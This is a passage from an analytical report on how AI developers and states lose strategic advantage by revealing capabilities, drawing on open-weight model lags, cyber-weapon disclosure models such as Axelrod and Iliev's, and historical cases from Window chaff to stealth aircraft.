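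The worst outcome is that someone else gets a copy of the model's weights, because the developer can't take it back. Publishing the weights is the surest way to let this happen, but a developer also risks it by installing a copy on a partner's machines or letting inspectors into the building where the weights are stored. A test over the internet exposes the weights much less, since the testers see only the model's answers.

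### How soon rivals catch up

Researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so the figures give a rough idea of how long an American lead lasts.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka calculates that a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grew because time passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

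The lag in cybersecurity is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares scores on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

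In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a somewhat shorter lag for a different model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model was four months behind on short tasks that test particular skills and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

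The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A possible reason for the difference is that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on material from the public tests.

Rivals also make progress on their own, so these lags don't measure how much lead a developer loses by revealing a system. Suppose a rival matches a system five months after its release. If the rival would have needed twelve months without the release, the release shortened the developer's lead by seven months. If the rival would have finished in five months anyway, the release didn't shorten the lead at all.

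The lags also start from the day a company released its model, but as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A release also leaks information in several ways at once, so we can't use a lag to separate the effect of the news from that of the outputs.

Anthropic announced Mythos without putting it on general sale. By late September, less than six months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with similar skills at attacking software had arrived. (A later section looks at Chinese systems said to match Mythos.) This is not a clean test of what the announcement gave away, because Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, could also learn from GPT-5.5, which scored almost as high as Mythos on Epoch's index. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens, the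 small pieces of text that models process, from GPT-5.5. A laboratory that withholds its model's outputs may therefore protect little of its lead while a competitor is selling a model nearly as good.

### Counting the months lost

The lags don't show how much of its lead a developer would lose by revealing a capability. The developer has to estimate how long its rival would take to match the capability with and without the revelation, and the difference is the lead it loses.

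Suppose a rival would need 12 months to build a certain system unaided, 9 months if it knew from the start that the system was possible, and 5 months if it could also train on the system's outputs. Announcing the system would then shorten the developer's lead by 3 months, and selling access would shorten it by 7. The 7 months include the 3, because a rival with the outputs also knows that the system exists.

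The result depends a good deal on the circumstances. The table assumes the rival works at a steady pace and that its earlier work remains useful after it learns more.

| Circumstances | Months lost by an announcement | Months lost by selling access |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 3 | 7 |
| The rival already knows the system is possible | 0 | 4 |
| News of the system would leak in 4 months anyway | 1 | 5 |
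| The rival is already halfway to building its own | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| The rival can't get enough chips for 8 months | 3 | 4 |
| The rival is pursuing the wrong method and would need 24 months unaided | 15 | 19 |

In the last case, most of the harm comes from the announcement itself. Even a vague statement can therefore be harmful, and a developer should find out what its rival is working on before making one. If the rival has too few chips, the outputs help it much less, because it has to wait for the hardware whatever it knows.

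A closed demonstration gives away more than an announcement but less than a sale. If the rival has a one in ten chance of getting the outputs in bulk, the expected loss is 3 + 0.1 × 4, or 3.4 months. If the chance is one in two, the expected loss is 5 months.

These estimates are less precise than they look. If the 12-month and 9-month figures could each be off by two months in either direction, an announcement could give away anything from nothing to 7 months. Intelligence about the rival's progress would narrow that range more than further study of the developer's own system would.

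How much of the lead remains may matter more than how much is lost. Suppose the developer wants six months to repair important software before the rival can attack it. Anthropic had a similar aim when it gave selected defenders early access to Mythos, and Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws. In the example, an announcement leaves nine months, which is enough, but selling access immediately leaves only five. The developer could announce the system now and start selling access about ten weeks later. By then the rival would have done a quarter of the work, and even with the system's outputs it would need almost four more months to finish, giving the developer about six months in total.

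## Cyber weapons and other capabilities that are spent when shown

A rival may need only days to disarm a cyber weapon, while it usually needs months to copy an AI system. Many cyber weapons depend on a flaw in the rival's software, which the rival can fix once it knows where to look.

A *zero-day* is a software flaw with no publicly available fix, and an *exploit* is code that uses a flaw. Libicki (2011), in *Cyberwar as a Confidence Game*, calls cyberattacks "self-depleting" and contrasts them with electronic warfare, where a powerful transmitter can drown out a weaker signal even if the weaker side did everything right. A cyberattack happens inside the enemy's own computers, so the attacker can only use openings the owner has left. The first attack is likely to do the most damage, because the owner then starts closing them.

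Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, shows how quickly an attacker can lose its investment in a cyber weapon. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) reports that the worm took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but that the flaws it exploited were patched within weeks of its discovery.

### Why cyber threats are hard to make

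Gartzke and Lindsay compare cyber weapons with nuclear ones. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because an enemy that had seen them still couldn't be sure of stopping them all. A state that threatens a cyberattack in enough detail to convince the target also tells the target what to repair, but without that detail the threat sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are "far better suited for winning than warning."

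They allow some exceptions. A state with a reputation for skilled hacking may make its rivals generally more cautious, as the United States probably did after Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks about its surveillance. A state can also reveal an attack that the target can't undo in time, such as one that uses a device hidden in hard-to-reach hardware.

The problem is most dangerous when the target is a rival's nuclear command system. Suppose state A has secretly disabled part of the network B would use to launch its missiles. A can't say so, because B would repair the network. B goes on making threats it may be unable to carry out, and A stands firm because it knows this. Each side expects the other to back down. If B found out, it might rush to use its remaining weapons, but Gartzke and Lindsay think it might also compromise. They consider an undiscovered attack more dangerous than a discovered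 one.

### What a state can show

*Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (Libicki, 2013), a RAND report for the US defense secretary's office, examines whether a state can still use such weapons to intimidate. According to Harris (2013), Libicki wants a demonstration to declare a capability, suggest that the state might use it in particular circumstances, and indicate that its use would really hurt.

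The obvious method is to break into a rival's system, leave proof of the break-in, and hope the rival's leaders hear about it. The technicians who find the proof may not pass it on, or may not explain it well. Even if they do, the attacker has only shown that it can get in. Making a system fail, and keep failing while its owners try to fix it, is much harder. Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a summary of the report, adds that a break-in may frighten leaders who can't tell the difference between getting into a system and being able to disable it. It also describes repeated break-ins, which suggest that the attacker can return at will.

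Leaders may dismiss a cyber threat because they think they can disconnect their military systems in wartime or win without them. In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (2018), Libicki adds that a state with general cyber capabilities may not be able to attack a particular target, and that even its own hackers can't be certain until they have got in. The damage also depends on how long the victim takes to recover, which may be unknown to both sides. Libicki expects that leaders who are tempted to attack will be optimists, so they will tend to assume that an unpredictable weapon won't work, though they would find an air raid harder to dismiss.

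Showing off a cyber weapon can weaken a state's other threats. Libicki warns that if the United States keeps drawing attention to its cyber options, rivals may conclude that it has become less willing to use other, more painful options.

A state can also hint at a capability instead of proving it. In the 2011 article, Libicki argues that a hint "leaves no specific trace and, hence, no specific fix." A government that suspects hidden code in its weapons can search for months, find nothing, and still not know whether the code is there. Libicki wanted to make other countries hesitate before building armed forces that depend on computer networks. Gartzke and Lindsay's objection to vague threats matters less for this purpose, because the hint doesn't have to win a concession by a deadline, as it probably would have to in a crisis.

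Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, propose that a state privately tell its rival about one flaw in the rival's system and make a demand, so that the rival becomes more afraid of the other flaws the state knows about. The rival learns how skilled the state is and sees it give up something valuable. The choice of flaw also indicates how much the state cares about the dispute, since giving up a way into a power grid shows more concern than giving up a way into an office database. Because the message is private, the rival can give in without public embarrassment.

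Neuman and Poznansky think the rival can be reasonably sure that the state's remaining weapons are at least as damaging as the one it revealed. That seems too strong, because a state with only one serious flaw to exploit could send the same message, although it would disarm itself by doing so. They acknowledge that the rival may misread the message, and that revealing one flaw may expose other operations that gain access in a similar way.

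### When to use a secret flaw

An owner that waits too long may lose a flaw without having used it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple model of the decision, which depends on three quantities:

- *Stakes* are what the owner would gain by using the flaw now. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the range of possible stakes in later years.
- *Stealth* (*S*) is the probability that the flaw will still be usable next year if the owner uses it now.
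- *Persistence* (*P*) is the probability that it will still be usable next year if the owner doesn't use it now.

The owner's best policy is to choose a threshold and use the flaw whenever the stakes reach it. Let *q* be the chance that they do so in a given year, and *G* the average stakes in the years when they do. Let *w* be the value today of one unit of gain next year. The flaw is then worth

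V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and *w* is 0.9. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses the flaw in two thirds of years, for an average gain of 4.5, and the formula gives a value of 3 / (0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77, the highest for any threshold. Using the flaw at every opportunity would be worth 5.47, and waiting for a 6 would be worth only 2.94.

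Higher persistence makes waiting safer, which raises the best threshold. Higher stealth lowers it, because the owner can probably use the flaw again. Waiting is also better when a few rare events matter far more than the rest, as they often do in international politics. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their safety by what they see in quiet years, since an attacker may be saving its best weapons.

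The same numbers determine how large a concession would justify a demonstration. Suppose the rival is certain to repair the flaw once it sees it. In a year when the stakes are only 1, the owner would otherwise keep the flaw for later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.77, or 4.15, so it should show the flaw only for a concession worth more than that. If the flaw were likely to expire soon, with persistence of 0.2 and stealth of 0.1, the owner would do better to use it at once, for a total value of about 1.35, and a much smaller concession would be enough to justify showing it.

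Axelrod and Iliev also apply the model to an economic weapon. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and China halted its exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China controlled 97 percent of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev thought that China had wasted the weapon on a minor dispute and could not use it again in the same way. But China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, and carmakers abroad ran short again. China's customers had known about their dependence for 15 years, but building mines and refineries costs far more than repairing software.

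### How long flaws stay secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits lasted an estimated 6.9 years on average after initial discovery. About a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical stockpile, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year. Once researchers had found a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit.

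Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap between researchers' discoveries. In their revised figures, 12.7 percent of flaws had more than one discoverer. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9 percent for Android in 2016 and 2017.

A government with a stockpile would want to know how often a rival has secretly found the same flaw, which is slightly different from what these figures measure. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study and notes that the study's sample is small and may be unusual. Still, both sets of figures suggest that a state could once expect to keep most of its secret flaws for at least a year.

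Those figures date from when finding flaws required scarce human experts. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that AI will ease this shortage, which has been the main limit on what states achieve with cyber operations. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, compares AI agents with human attackers and finds that the skill required has fallen sharply.

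The evidence that flaws now stay usable for less time is mostly indirect. If a state was secretly holding any of the flaws that defenders found with Claude Mythos Preview, it lost them as the patches went out. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many flaws were lost this way, so the 2017 figures can't simply be adjusted for AI.

Axelrod and Iliev considered what happens when a growing market leads more people to search for software flaws. An unused cyber weapon becomes less likely to keep working, so it is less valuable and its owner should use it sooner and for lower stakes. They were not writing about AI, but by the same logic, AI should make states more willing to reveal a flaw and also more willing to attack with one before somebody else finds it.

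A patch doesn't end the danger at once, because many owners are slow to install it. This delay is riskier now that attackers can use AI to turn published patches into working attacks, as Lee did with Firefox.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency developed, is the best-known case of a cyber weapon that still worked after it became public. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world, disrupting British hospitals among many other victims. The United States blamed North Korea. In June the NotPetya attack, which American and British officials attributed to the Russian military, also used it and caused billions of dollars in damage.

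By then the patch had been available for weeks, so EternalBlue no longer worked against anyone who had installed it. The agency suffered both kinds of loss, because it had also lost control of who used EternalBlue, and other states now had a finished weapon that still worked against everyone else.

A state that wants to show a capability should avoid handing over working code. It can identify a flaw for the rival to confirm, which gives away less than a tested exploit would. Using the weapon is riskier, because the victim may recover a copy. In the Second World War, fear that an enemy would copy a weapon helped keep some weapons out of use.

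WannaCry's makers, however, got one exploit, not the people or methods that had produced it, and they couldn't use it to make another. A rival that obtained an AI system that finds flaws could use it to make new exploits.

### A weapon and the system that makes weapons

Suppose a state's AI system has found 40 usable flaws in a rival's software and finds 10 more each month. If the state reveals one and the rival repairs only that one, the state loses that flaw but keeps the system, which finds another in about three days.

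The rival may do more than that, though, because programmers often make the same kind of mistake in many places, and one example can help the rival find all the others. If half the flaws the system finds are of the kind the state reveals, and the rival eliminates that kind completely, the stock falls from 40 to 20 and the system finds only 5 new flaws a month. Rebuilding the stock would then take four months, and the system would still find flaws at the lower rate afterward.

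The state can limit this loss by choosing an example carefully. Defenders learn little about where else to search from a flaw of a familiar kind, and the state may lose almost nothing by revealing a flaw in a program that the rival doesn't use for anything important. But an easy example also proves less, because the rival may reasonably doubt that the system could find flaws in its best-defended software.

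Under Neuman and Poznansky's proposal, a state that reveals one flaw may have no others. A system that finds flaws also helps with this weakness, because if it can find new ones in several programs chosen by the rival, it can probably find more. The rival still wouldn't know whether the state could turn them into a serious attack. Former CIA director Michael Hayden, whom Neuman and Poznansky quote, said that an attacker often needs "a handcrafted tool for the specific target." The attacker also needs a way into the target's network and an understanding of how the targeted system works.

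An AI system that finds software flaws also loses value over time. If the rival runs an equally good system on its own software, it can repair many of the flaws before anyone exploits them. Open-weight models trail the leading models on cyber tasks by only months, whereas the average exploit once lasted for years. A state that hides its system for several years may therefore have no advantage left to reveal. New software brings new flaws, so the system may always find some, but it will find fewer that the rival has missed.

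### Which AI capabilities are spent when shown

The comparison with cyber weapons fits best when an AI capability depends on something specific that a rival can change quickly, and poorly when the capability would work whatever the rival did. Most cases fall somewhere between.

| AI capability | What the rival can do after a demonstration | Does showing it use it up? |
|---|---|---|
| A particular exploit written by AI | Repair the flaw | Yes, wherever the owner installs the repair |
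| Hidden access to a rival's network | Search for the access and remove it | Yes, if the rival finds all of it |
| Images that fool a rival's AI target recognition | Retrain the system on similar images | Partly, because other images may still fool it |
| Predicting a commander's decisions | Change habits or act less predictably | Largely, if the commander can do this under pressure |
| Finding hidden submarines | Make them quieter or move them to safer waters | Slowly, over years |
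| Finding new software flaws | Repair a whole class of flaws and use a finder of its own | Only in part |
| Designing better computer chips | Try to copy the designs or methods | No, the main risk is copying |

A single system can belong in several rows. For example, an AI agent might find a flaw, break into a military network and remain there undetected. Its owner would lose little by showing in a laboratory that the agent can find flaws in unrelated software. Demonstrating the agent inside the rival's network would reveal both the flaw and the hidden access, and the rival would know which computers to disconnect.

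## How states unveiled secret weapons and kept the designs

States have often shown what a weapon does while hiding how it works. CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* reprints a 1947 lecture by the British physicist R. V. Jones, who admitted that any statement about a country's defences gives a potential enemy valuable information, but added that countries had found such statements worthwhile anyway. How much the enemy gains has varied widely. For each weapon below, it helps to ask what the owner showed and withheld, what the rival learned, and how the rival responded.

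### Window

Radar finds a bomber by the radio waves that bounce off it. A metal strip half as long as the radio wavelength reflects the waves strongly, so an aircraft that scatters thousands of strips fills the enemy's screens with false echoes. In the Second World War, Britain called these strips *Window* and Germany called them *Düppel*.

Britain couldn't use Window without revealing its design, because the strips fell to the ground in enemy territory. Anyone who measured a strip could double its length to find the wavelength it jammed. The strips Germany later dropped on Britain were 80 centimetres long, according to *WW2 German Anti-Radar Chaff (Düppel) Fragments*, which would suit a wavelength of about 1.6 metres.

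Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, wanted to use Window, a radar-jamming foil, to protect the crews. Sholto Douglas of Fighter Command objected that German bombers would soon use it against British radar. The War Cabinet decided the risks were too great, according to the history blog The History Man at Large (2011). Germany held back for the same reason, as the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains. *Düppel considerations* reports that German engineers had been testing foil since 1941. But neither side was sure that the other knew of the technique, according to the Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*.

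By the spring of 1943 most German bombers were in Russia, and far more British bombers were flying to Germany than a year earlier. The foil was still easy to copy, but Germany would now get less use from a copy. The British government approved Window on July 15, and the Royal Air Force first dropped it over Hamburg on July 24. It lost 12 of the 791 aircraft it sent, or 1.5 percent, according to RallyPoint's *Operation Gomorrah is launched*.

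German scientists knew exactly what the strips were, as Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)* notes, and German bombers were dropping their own within weeks. German night fighters changed their tactics, and over the following months they received a longer-wavelength radar that the existing strips didn't jam. Britain suffered both copying loss and countermeasure loss, but the copying loss was smaller than it had feared because Germany already had the idea. While Britain delayed using Window, it lost bombers that the strips might have saved.

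### The proximity fuze

An ordinary anti-aircraft shell explodes when it hits something or after a set time, so most shells miss. The American *proximity fuze* was a small radio in the shell that detected waves reflected from an aircraft and set off the explosive within about 70 feet of it.

Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze* describes how the Allies kept the enemy from getting the fuze. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the American and British war effort, didn't want it used where anyone might find an unexploded shell on the ground, so the first fuzes went to ships in the South Pacific. Shells that missed were also supposed to destroy themselves. The navy introduced the fuze in the Atlantic and Mediterranean about six months later, partly because the Germans were more likely than the Japanese to have equipment for detecting and jamming its signal.

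The cruiser USS *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber with the proximity fuze on January 5, 1943, according to Kolakowski, in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History*. The American chiefs didn't agree to share the fuze with ground forces until June 1944. Allen explains for the Warfare History Network that American air commanders feared German gunners would turn captured fuzes on Allied aircraft. When Germany attacked in the Ardennes that December, an American officer fired the new shells before General Eisenhower gave permission.

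The Germans may then have captured thousands of these proximity fuzes. Salisbury, in *Proximity Fuze Jamming*, recalls that they took 20,000. *Shells hunt targets by radio*, a 1945 article, instead describes an ammunition dump that the Germans overran and the Americans recovered intact. In both accounts, the Germans never realised what they had captured. Salisbury attributes this to German engineers having ruled out such a fuze because they thought no radio could survive being fired from a gun. The Germans may have had the complete design, but without a leak revealing that the fuze existed, they had no reason to open a shell and look.

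Salisbury had also found a way to interfere with the fuze, although Merle Tuve, who led its development, was telling the military that nobody could. Salisbury built a transmitter that made test shells burst at about 4,000 feet instead of 30 or 40. A German engineer with a sample might have done the same, so the Allies had good reason to worry about countermeasures as well as copying.

Their precautions didn't stop Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer who worked for Soviet intelligence, from giving a fuze to his Soviet contact as a Christmas present in 1944, according to a CIA account of Soviet espionage. An estimated one million people had taken part in developing, making or using the fuze. The Allies kept it from their wartime enemies, but the Soviet Union, which got it while still an ally, soon became a rival.

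### The atomic bomb

In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the University of Chicago, chaired by James Franck, proposed that the United States demonstrate the atomic bomb before using it on Japan. The committee suggested exploding one in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations.

Officials and scientists who discussed a demonstration objected that the bomb might fail. If the Americans announced the place in advance, Japan might move prisoners of war there or attack the aircraft. An explosion that destroyed nothing might also fail to impress Japan's leaders. Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

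These objections were about whether Japan would be convinced. Leaking the design to Japan was hardly a concern, because Japan had no time to build a bomb of its own. But the United States had very few bombs, and a demonstration would have used one up, even though it wouldn't have given away the design. The Franck committee was also thinking about other countries. It warned that, without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would start in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration that such weapons existed. Exploding a bomb over a desert would have revealed their existence about as much as exploding one over a city.

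On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The *Smyth Report* explained the basic physics and described how the project had produced uranium and plutonium for bombs. Officials hoped the report would show the project's scientists what they could and could not discuss. Smyth and the reviewers included material that other scientists already knew or could easily work out. They left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, as well as implosion, the method that set off the Nagasaki bomb.

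Readers still learned that several ways of making bomb material had worked, which could save another country from pursuing methods that didn't. A later edition also dropped a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from running, so anyone who compared the editions could see which fact the censors regretted releasing. An AI developer takes the same risk when it quietly removes a detail from a technical report that rivals have already downloaded.

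Nobody knows how much time the *Smyth Report* saved the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had already given Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it.

### Fallout from the hydrogen bomb

On November 1, 1952, the United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb, called Mike, on a Pacific atoll. It kept the design secret, but radioactive dust from the test drifted around the world. In 1990 Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued, in an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) republished, that this fallout may have given Soviet scientists the essential secret by showing them that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression.

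American scientists learned a lot about Soviet bombs from their fallout. According to History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name*, debris can show which materials a bomb used, whether fusion took place, and whether the fission and fusion reactions began near each other. After a Soviet test in August 1953, a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe examined the debris and disputed that the device was a true hydrogen bomb.

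Bethe had argued against holding the Mike test (Wellerstein, 2012, *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*). When Hirsch and Mathews asked whether Mike's fallout could have tipped off the Soviets, Bethe immediately said yes. But Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reports that other Los Alamos veterans disagreed. Carson Mark doubted that anyone could have worked out Mike's construction from its debris. Edward Teller and others thought Andrei Sakharov, who led the Soviet design work, was clever enough to have invented the bomb independently.

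Sakharov's memoirs say that he tried what Hirsch and Mathews suspected. After the Mike test, he and a colleague collected boxes of fresh snow to look for traces of the bomb, but a chemist accidentally poured the concentrated sample down the drain. A spy is another possible explanation. The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) reports that Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman blame one at Los Alamos, but that historians called their case sketchy.

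The timing also counts against the fallout theory, though not decisively. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that the bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1953 released 20 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb, but it used a different design from Mike's. Soviet physicists didn't settle on the idea behind Mike until the spring of 1954, and they tested it in November 1955. If they had learned it from Mike's fallout, they were slow to use it. But new American tests that same spring gave them more debris to study. Fallout can reveal part of a design, but nobody has shown that it did so in this case.

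### Stealth aircraft

*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) traces how the United States revealed its stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect, in stages over 13 years. In 1975 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was paying companies to design an aircraft that could escape radar. On August 22, 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly," but did not disclose that the Air Force was acquiring a stealth fighter, the F-117.

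Domestic politics strongly influenced the timing. President Carter was facing criticism for cancelling the B-1 bomber, and the F-117 would soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter's administration of playing politics by announcing stealth technology before an election, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117 itself, which had been in service for five years by then.

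Twelve days later the Air Force displayed the B-2 stealth bomber. It kept guests at a distance in front of the aircraft so they couldn't see the engine exhausts, but *Aviation Week* photographed the bomber from a small plane overhead.

Soviet analysts had followed the subject in the Western press for years. A CIA memorandum from August 1988 concluded that they probably used this coverage to direct their research and spying, but that special access controls had limited how much useful information reached reporters. The Soviets had also bought information about the B-2's radar from an engineer, as the FBI discovered in 1981.

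The Soviet Union probably had little trouble with the theory behind stealth. Lockheed, which built the F-117, had used equations published by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev. In the CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984), analysts judged that Soviet scientists understood the theory about as well as American ones. The analysts were certain that the Soviet Union had no stealth programme in the 1970s, and thought it had probably intensified its research in the early 1980s because the Americans were so obviously interested. That looks like an existence leak, though the CIA was estimating what the Soviets had done and why.

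Building an effective defence was harder. American intelligence predicted in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least a decade. The CIA was unusually well placed to judge, because Adolf Tolkachev, a leading Soviet radar designer, had been spying for it since 1977. Some Soviet commentators in the late 1980s thought their existing defences could cope, according to Wavell Room, a British military website. In the 1991 Gulf War, the F-117 was very effective against Iraq.

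Combat eventually exposed the aircraft itself. Serbian missiles shot down an F-117 in 1999, and Serbia reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia.

### Did stealth drain the Soviet budget?

Mahnken argues that a state can reveal a weapon to make its rival spend money on defence. The Soviet Union had long spent heavily on protecting its airspace, and American strategists hoped that new bombers would encourage it to spend even more on radars and interceptors, leaving less for weapons that threatened the United States.

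The United States developed the B-1 openly, so the Soviet Union knew early on that it would have to defend against a bomber that flew very low. Reagan revived the programme in 1981, and the Air Force bought 100 aircraft. The B-1 also influenced the design of a Soviet bomber, the Tu-160.

In an article with the same title, Mahnken (2021) counts the unveilings of the F-117 and B-2 as successful uses of this strategy. After the United States deployed the F-117, the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8 percent a year, according to the longer study. Mahnken also cites Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who said in 1987 that America's ability to get through Soviet defences had already cost the Soviet Union the equivalent of more than $120 billion.

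The dates don't support the claim about the unveilings. The United States secretly deployed the F-117 in 1983 and didn't show it until 1988. Any Soviet response before then may have been to Brown's announcement, press reports or intelligence from spies, but it can't have been to the unveilings. Within weeks of the unveilings, Mikhail Gorbachev announced large cuts in Soviet forces, and the Soviet Union dissolved three years later.

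Soviet air defence spending might have risen even without stealth. Until the early 1960s the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons, and afterwards air defence still took up about 15 percent of its military budget. In the 1980s it also had to prepare for the revived B-1 and American cruise missiles. A 1986 CIA paper also describes budget pressure from the growing complexity and cost of Soviet weapons in general.

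Growth of 8 percent a year raises a budget by 47 percent in five years. If Soviet air defence spending would have grown by 5 percent a year without stealth, then stealth would have made the final budget only about 15 percent larger. Nobody knows what the growth rate without stealth would have been. Weinberger's estimate is also weak evidence, because it appeared in an annual report to Congress, which set the Pentagon's budget.

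Soviet officials at least understood the idea. The Soviet armed forces' newspaper, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complained that stealth might become part of a policy of "economic attrition." But a government that recognises such a strategy can also refuse to go along with it.

Mahnken has a more convincing example from earlier in the Cold War. The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile in response to American plans for fast, high-flying aircraft such as the XB-70 bomber. The United States never deployed most of these aircraft and instead used low-flying bombers, which the new Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stop. A specific American programme led to these Soviet purchases, although the United States hadn't started it to waste Soviet money. Mahnken doubts that such a strategy would work as well against China, whose economy is much stronger than the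 Soviet Union's was.

### What kept the designs safe

| Weapon | What the owner showed | What it held back | What the rival learned | How the rival responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | The strips themselves | Nothing | That Britain was using an idea Germany already had | Used its own foil within weeks, then changed its tactics and radar |
| Proximity fuze | Its effects, at first only at sea | The fuze | Germany apparently learned nothing, but a spy gave the Soviet Union a fuze | Germany had no specific defence |
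| Atomic bomb | Two attacks and an official history | The bomb's design and most of the engineering | That it worked, and which production methods had succeeded | The Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949, with help from spies |
| Hydrogen bomb | An explosion and its fallout | The design | That it worked, and possibly that it used compression | The Soviet Union tested a similar design in 1955 |
| B-1 | The programme, its cost and its rough performance | Some technical details | What kind of attack to prepare for | Built defences and a similar bomber |
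| F-117 and B-2 | First the technology, later the aircraft | Materials, electronics and exact performance | That stealth was good enough to put into service | Stepped up research but probably had no good defence for years |

A design was safest when the rival saw the weapon's effects without getting a sample. Bombers left the enemy a sample of Window every time they used it. The fuze's owners were able to keep samples from the enemy for nearly two years by choosing where to fire it. Fallout from the hydrogen bomb also served as a sample, and the bomb's owners could not control where it went.

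It also helped if the rival couldn't do much with what it learned. Soviet scientists understood the theory of stealth, but American intelligence thought they lacked the sensors, computers and test ranges to defend against it quickly. Mahnken proposes judging a disclosure partly by how fast the rival could respond and how much effort this would take. His other criteria are how important the rival considers the weapon, how its bureaucracy would react, and how quickly the owner could take the next step. The United States could take that step quickly in 1988 because it had the B-2 ready to follow the F-117.

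The cases are a biased sample, however, because historians can only study secrets that became public. The experimental American stealth aircraft TACIT BLUE made 135 flights in the early 1980s, and the Pentagon didn't acknowledge it until 1996. Some states must have concealed weapons so well that nobody has written about them, which makes concealment look less successful than it was. But a rival that learns a lot from an unveiling has little reason to admit it, so some unveilings that look safe may have leaked design details. Most of the cases also come from the United States and Britain, which have opened many of their archives.

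### Which of these conditions AI meets

A developer can keep samples of its AI system away from rivals by running the system on its own computers and showing visitors only selected results. The Allies similarly protected the proximity fuze by at first firing it only over the sea, where the enemy could not recover duds. Selling access to the system is more like dropping Window, the foil strips used to confuse radar, because rivals can collect the outputs just as the enemy could collect the strips.

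An AI developer has much less time before rivals catch up than the United States had with stealth aircraft. The United States used the F-117 in secret for five years and still had a lead when it unveiled the aircraft, whereas recent leads over open-weight AI models have lasted only months. A shortage of advanced chips could slow a rival, as a lack of computers and test ranges slowed the Soviet response to stealth, but only while the shortage lasted.

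Revealing that a capability exists may now leak little, as it did with Window, if several laboratories have already announced that capability. It could still leak a lot if rivals believe the capability is impossible, as the Germans believed of the proximity fuze. A developer therefore needs to know what its rivals have ruled out as well as what they are building.

Spies are a greater danger to an AI developer than they were to the builders of the atomic bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but the Soviets still had to spend years building reactors and producing plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

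## Choosing between exact figures, thresholds and silence

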